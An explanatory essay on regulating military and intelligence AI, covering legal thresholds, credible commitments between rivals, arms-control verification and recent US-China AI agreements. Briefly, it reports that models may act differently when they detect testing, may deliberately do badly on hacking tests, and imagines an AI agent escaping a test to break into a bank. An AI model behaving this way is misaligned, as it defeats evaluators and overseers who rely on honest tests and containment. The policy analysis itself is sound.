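Suppose lawmakers start work on a bill when the best model can complete two-hour tasks, and the bill requires special approval for any model that can complete eight-hour tasks. If the bill takes two years to pass, the best model will by then be able to complete 200-hour tasks. Many cheap models will have reached eight hours long before that, so the regulator will have far more applications than anyone planned for.

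Legislatures don't have to work a hundred times faster as a result. A law against reading citizens' mail without a warrant doesn't need rewriting when someone finds a faster way to open letters. There is also more time to write military rules than the table suggests, because agencies often adopt a model long after its release. Congress passes a defense bill every year, and Nguyen wants it to put the limits on military and intelligence AI in that bill.

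Rules go out of date fastest when they set a fixed technical threshold. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. If better methods cut the calculations needed for a given ability by 90 percent a year, two years later a company could match such a model with 10^24 calculations and not have to report it. The limits in American chip controls have the same weakness. Fixed thresholds are still attractive because a company can tell in advance whether they apply, and an official can check.

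A rule can instead depend on a test of what a model can do. For example, it could restrict a model to approved users if the model can break into a well-defended network. Such a rule covers even a small model as soon as it becomes dangerous. But someone has to keep making harder tests, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. How long testing delays a model depends largely on the number of staff. If experts need 1,000 hours to check a model's answers, one person takes about half a year and 25 people take a week.

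Rules about conduct, such as a ban on mass surveillance of citizens, apply whichever model an agency uses. "Any lawful use" resembles such a rule, but what it allows in practice depends more on the technology. Suppose the law lets an agency buy records of where millions of phones have been. When analysts had to read the records themselves, they could follow a few hundred people, and lawmakers may have seen no need for a limit. With AI, the agency could legally follow everyone. Anthropic made this argument about surveillance, and it is a good reason for Congress to revisit the law, whether or not a company should be the one to insist.

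Making a named person responsible for what a system does may be the most durable approach. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012, even as AI has changed enormously. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions because people still can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. But the forces the directive governs are changing quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon set the deadlines exactly two months after Hegseth proposed the command.

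Requiring a person to be responsible for a system barely delays its entry into service, which is why both Biden's officials and Trump's could support the requirement. It does slow the system's use, because the responsible person must be able to check what the machine recommends. A commander who must approve 340 targets in a ten-hour day has less than two minutes for each. A rule that required a minimum time per target, or evidence from a second source, would slow the strikes and make the commander's approval a real check.

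## Promises and agreements between rivals, and how they could be checked

A limit that a government sets for itself reassures a rival only if the rival can see it and expects it to last. Biden's limits on national security AI lasted 19 months before Trump replaced them, and parts of the new policy are secret. An agreement between two countries could bind both and last longer. But each would want to check that the other was keeping it, which would be hard because spy agencies hide most of what they do.

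### Making a promise believable

Patell and Guest consider a case in which the United States is about to acquire AI that would let it dominate every other country. It wants its rivals to believe that it will never threaten their survival, because otherwise they may start a preventive war while they still can. Private assurances won't help much, because a government that planned to attack would give the same ones.

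A promise is more believable if the government making it would lose a lot by breaking it. Suppose an aggressive American government values domination at 100 and keeping its word at 40. If it spends 30 on a gesture of goodwill, it ends up with 70 by attacking or 10 by keeping its word, so it still prefers to attack. An aggressive government would be willing to make such gestures, since it gains the most if its rivals leave it alone. A deposit of 70 that it loses only by attacking works better, because it then ends up with 30 by attacking or 40 by keeping its word.

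Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the deposit. The United States could house many of them in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet. The host could destroy them if Washington attacked anyone. A very powerful attacker might seize the chips first, but it would have to strike the host and its main victim at the same time.

A more ambitious approach is to remove the option of attacking, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee". American AI systems could lack the skills needed to design decisive weapons, or refuse to use those skills no matter who asked. But nobody knows how to make AI refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo its refusal training. Weapons could also have locks that let them fire only after an enemy attack, but the owner might trick a lock into detecting an attack that never happened. A lock that disables a missile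 over a rival's territory is harder to trick because it depends only on the missile's location.

All these commitments could weaken as the state that made them grows stronger, which Patell and Guest call the "power shift" problem. A deposit of $1 trillion is about 3 percent of America's yearly output, but it would be 0.3 percent if AI made the economy ten times as large. A state that no longer needed other countries would also care less about its reputation. The other main difficulty, which they call the "type shift" problem, is that intentions change. New leaders take office, and old ones may become more ambitious once nobody can stop them.

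In a 2026 book, the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that political upheaval within a country sometimes leads rivals to sign arms agreements, because they can no longer rely on informal understandings.

Patell and Guest don't expect any of these measures to fully reassure a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it. The measures are more useful with a rival that is unsure, because a small increase in its confidence may be enough to make waiting look better than war. If that rival expects to catch up in five years, the commitment to restraint only has to last that long.

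Some weaker measures are available now. An American president normally has to tell Congress's intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins, but can sometimes limit the notice to eight congressional leaders. Other exceptions could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. Closing these exceptions would make a secret attack politically riskier. The laws would need careful wording to cover an attack by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and end within an hour. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress, for example, covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and was likely to last more than a week. Such laws could backfire if rivals took them as a sign that the United States already had a new weapon.

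### Why arms control is rare

Arms control is rare, even though two states that both stop building weapons can keep the same balance of power for less money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse it because inspectors who see enough to check a treaty may also see enough to help an attacker. The usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

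In a simplified mathematical model of treaty cheating, a state can try to build a banned weapon in secret, and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success. In arbitrary units, success is worth 20 to the state, the treaty is worth 4, and the resources used in each attempt are worth 0.5. Before counting the possible loss of the treaty, an attempt is therefore worth 0.1 × 20 − 0.5, or 1.5, on average. The state loses the treaty's value if the weapon works, because everyone then knows about it, or if inspectors catch a failed attempt. To deter cheating, the chance of that loss must be at least 1.5 ÷ 4, or 37.5 percent. Successful attempts account for 10 percentage points of this, so inspectors must catch at least 31 percent of failed attempts to make up the rest.

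If better technology doubles the chance of success to 20 percent, cheating is worth 3.5 and inspectors must catch 84 percent of attempts. But more thorough inspections also reveal more about the state's defenses. If inspections that catch more than 60 percent of attempts would reveal enough to make the state worth attacking, then a treaty that was possible before the technology improved is no longer possible.

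Iraq had stopped its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed people on inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons programs also protected Saddam, so inspecting it could have shown his enemies how to kill him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had something to hide, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

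States have agreed to limits more easily when they could verify compliance without inspections. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 restrained the building of large warships for over a decade, because spies could see a battleship under construction and it took years to finish. The same governments failed to limit air forces, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers and Britain didn't want inspectors to discover how few military supplies it had left.

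The United States and the Soviet Union found a way to verify their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles while protecting military secrets. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. They later proposed a sensor at a missile factory that would recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a similar device used under the treaty, which measured neutrons to distinguish two missiles that looked identical from the outside.

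### Why secret uses of AI are the hardest to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 military technologies to see whether an outsider can tell military uses of each from civilian ones, and how closely each is tied to the wider economy and the armed forces. Nuclear plants that make fuel can also make material for bombs, so checking them requires inspectors. But these plants are separate from most of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about either. This is partly why many countries accept nuclear inspections.

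Satellites are harder to inspect because they have many uses and almost any satellite could hide a weapon. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American space shuttle, and the talks failed. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same "dead zone" for arms control, because military AI will look much like civilian AI and both will be built into almost everything.

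Their forecast is more convincing about using AI than about training it. Coe and Vaynman make a similar distinction for nuclear weapons. Checking a ban on making bomb material would involve inspecting a few large plants, while checking a ban on turning that material into bombs could require searching many military bases. Training a frontier model also takes large, expensive sites, but running one takes far fewer chips and can happen almost anywhere.

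The difficulty of checking agreements is clearest in spying. To prove that it wasn't using AI to break into a rival's networks, an agency would have to open its computers, which contain its targets and perhaps the names of its sources. Letting the rival inspect the software flaws the agency had collected would destroy their value, because the rival could repair each flaw it saw. A missile, by contrast, still works after an inspector has counted it. Even a list of the languages an agency translates would help others guess whose calls it intercepts.

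Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they have. For example, two governments could agree not to hack each other's nuclear command systems without revealing anything about their models. A victim might recognize a violation from its effects, but only after the damage was done. This approach wouldn't cover spying that has no visible effects.

### Ways of checking

| Method | What it can reveal | What it exposes | How ready it is |
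|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | More computing power than a state has declared | Where its computing power is and how much it has | Sales records exist but miss smuggled chips |
| Inspecting data centers | Undeclared machines and perhaps their work | Models, research and customers' data | Inspectors could count machines now but not safely check their work |
| Chips that report or limit their use | Banned training or other banned work | Little, unless the design has a hidden flaw | Probably years away |
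| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Anything the person knows | Available but unpredictable |
| Spying | Undeclared sites, plans and orders | The spies' methods, if they share their evidence | Already in use |

Chip counts work best for large projects. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a cluster of 100,000 needs 150 megawatts, and satellites can spot its power lines and cooling equipment. A cluster of 760 chips, which is enough for an agency that only wants to run a model, needs about 1.1 megawatts and might fit in an ordinary office building. A count would also start from bad data, because smugglers have brought many chips into China. The Chinese government would be unlikely to declare those chips unless the United States let it keep them.

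Inspectors in a data center can check serial numbers, but they can't learn from them what the machines are doing. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspections rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. AI has no equivalent, and researchers can't yet examine a model's weights and agree on what harm it could do. An inspector with access to the weights might also copy them.

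Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose sealing each AI chip together with a second processor. The second processor could prove to outsiders that the chip had followed agreed rules, or prevent the chip from breaking them. If someone tampered with the seal, the device would disable itself. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may take several years to develop, and the many chips already in use don't have it.

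Each country would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. People have long suspected the NSA of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie propose giving each chip two security processors, one from each side, and locking the chip if the processors' results don't match. This might double the cost of the security equipment, but they think that would be acceptable even if it raised that cost from 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent.

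Inspectors would also examine one finished device in every thousand. If a factory slipped 1,000 altered devices into the supply, the chance that inspectors would examine at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. With 5,000 altered devices, it is over 99 percent. But someone who wants to remove a model from the system may need only one altered device, and the chance that inspectors would examine it is 0.1 percent. Such checks are therefore much better at preventing secret training than at stopping a spy agency from obtaining a model to use in secret.

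Whistleblowers are more likely to reveal large projects than small ones. If 500 people know about a project and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it each year, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is over 99 percent. If only 20 people know, it is 18 percent. Relying on whistleblowers would probably favor China, since an engineer who exposed a secret Chinese project would risk a harsher punishment than an American who exposed a secret American one.

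Spying would remain necessary under any agreement, because inspectors can visit only the places they know about. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to search for hidden chips and report what they find to an international body. But an agency that reveals how it learned of a secret data center may lose its source. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites they used to check compliance with their agreement on nuclear missiles. Governments could make the same promise about satellites that watch data centers, but they are unlikely to accept hacking as a form of inspection.

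### How much a cheat gains before anyone notices

If models' time horizons, the length of tasks they can handle, double every 3.6 months and inspectors discover a secret project after six months, the cheater's models can handle tasks 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, times as long as those of a rival that stood still. If the rival then needs another three months to restart work, the ratio grows to about 5.7. If time horizons doubled every seven months instead, the ratio after six months would be about 1.8.

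A cheater's relative lead would be smaller if the agreement slowed progress instead of stopping it. If both states could let time horizons double once a year, an honest state would improve by a factor of 1.4 in six months, and a cheater improving at full speed would be only 2.2 times ahead. The honest state would also have kept its researchers and working data centers, which would help it respond. This favors a speed limit over a complete pause, though a speed limit is harder to check because inspectors can't treat every large training run as a breach.

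This calculation assumes that a hidden project would progress as fast as an open one. It would probably be slower, since it would have fewer chips and couldn't freely hire people or test its models on millions of users. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that permitting a moderate amount of what the treaty limits would also make cheating less attractive. They point out that a cap of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs matter much less to a state whose rival has 100. Similarly, a secret AI model would be less dangerous if every party already had a good one.

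### The dispute over what to limit

Computing power is the easiest thing to measure from outside, but a fixed limit on it in a treaty would soon become outdated, as such limits do in American law. Governments rarely revise treaties often enough to keep the limit current.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits based on ability instead, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. AI companies would agree on how far their models could exceed human ability, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of four is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as someone choosing among four equally likely options.

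Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and changes smoothly, so a company could see a limit approaching. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's figures four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on the idea. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

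Kaplan's objections would be even more serious between states. A company trying to stay under the limit has a reason to make its model look less capable, perhaps by keeping anything that resembles the test out of its training data. A government could do the same, or submit a weaker model and keep the better one for its spies. Tests of hacking ability would measure something closer to what rivals fear, but a model can also deliberately do badly on them. An agreement would probably also need to limit computing power, so that inspectors had something physical to check.

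### A treaty that held and one that didn't

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Both countries met the treaty's limits by the 2018 deadline. The treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year, during which inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. The two governments extended the treaty for five years in 2021, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts.

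The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits New START and several earlier treaties with making the rivalry between the United States and Russia more predictable. New START inspections paused during the pandemic and never resumed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the treaty's system for sharing information. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's limits. American officials could no longer confirm that it did, but they saw no sign of a large breach before the treaty expired in February 2026. Missile silos and submarine bases were still visible by satellite, and a few extra warheads would have made little difference to either country.

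The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned an entire class of weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union helped write it and broke it from the start. Much of the illegal work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that made drugs and vaccines. The Soviet weapons program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. In 1980 the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty but couldn't prove it.

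Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons program was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. The Biological Weapons Convention had by then been in effect for more than 14 years. President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969, but nobody could check this, and a former Soviet official later said that he and his colleagues had never believed it.

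The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) complains more broadly that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The Soviet case partly supports this, since the United States stayed in the treaty after making its accusation. But it had already given up its own biological weapons for other reasons, and leaving would not have exposed Biopreparat.

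A limit on the largest AI training sites could work somewhat like New START, because satellites can find the sites and a small breach might not matter much. A ban on using AI for certain kinds of spying would be closer to the biological weapons treaty, because the banned work would look civilian from outside and a government might not discover a breach until someone defected.

### What governments have agreed so far

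No treaty specifically limits how the United States or China uses AI in war or intelligence. Older treaties still apply, so an army that uses AI to choose targets must distinguish soldiers from civilians. On AI itself, the two governments have made only political declarations, which neither can enforce.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not binding and included no way to verify compliance. It was still useful, because neither country gains much by letting a machine start a nuclear war, and officials in both can now cite the statement against anyone who proposes doing so.

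Talks resumed under Trump, who agreed with Xi in May 2026 to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials met in New York before Xi's visit to Washington in September and discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other of threats. At the summit, the governments set up the dialogue, with another round due in November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

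*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that Washington wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Neither quoted passage defines an incident. A narrow definition might cover only accidents, such as an American company's AI agent escaping from a test and breaking into a Chinese bank. A quick explanation could then keep Beijing from mistaking the break-in for an attack. Neither government is likely to report its own spying to the other.

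After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as adding that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

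A promise to keep humans involved in major actions depends on how "major" and "involved" are defined. An army might consider it minor to launch a swarm of drones that pick their own targets, even if the victims consider it major. An officer who spends only 20 seconds approving each target is still involved. A written agreement could list the actions that need a human order, but a rival watching a strike from outside couldn't tell whether a person had approved it.

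Wider talks have produced more documents but no binding limits on military AI. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, but the forum works by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding ban by 2026 on weapons that kill without human control. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee voted 156 to five for a non-binding call to finish the groundwork for negotiations, with the United States and Russia voting against.

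A separate series of summits deals with military AI more broadly. The United States and China endorsed a general call for responsible use in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, about 60 countries backed a more detailed plan, but China did not. In February 2026, at the third summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not sign.

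The incident channel requires less of the two countries than any of these texts does, since neither has to give up a capability or admit inspectors. But it will help only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.
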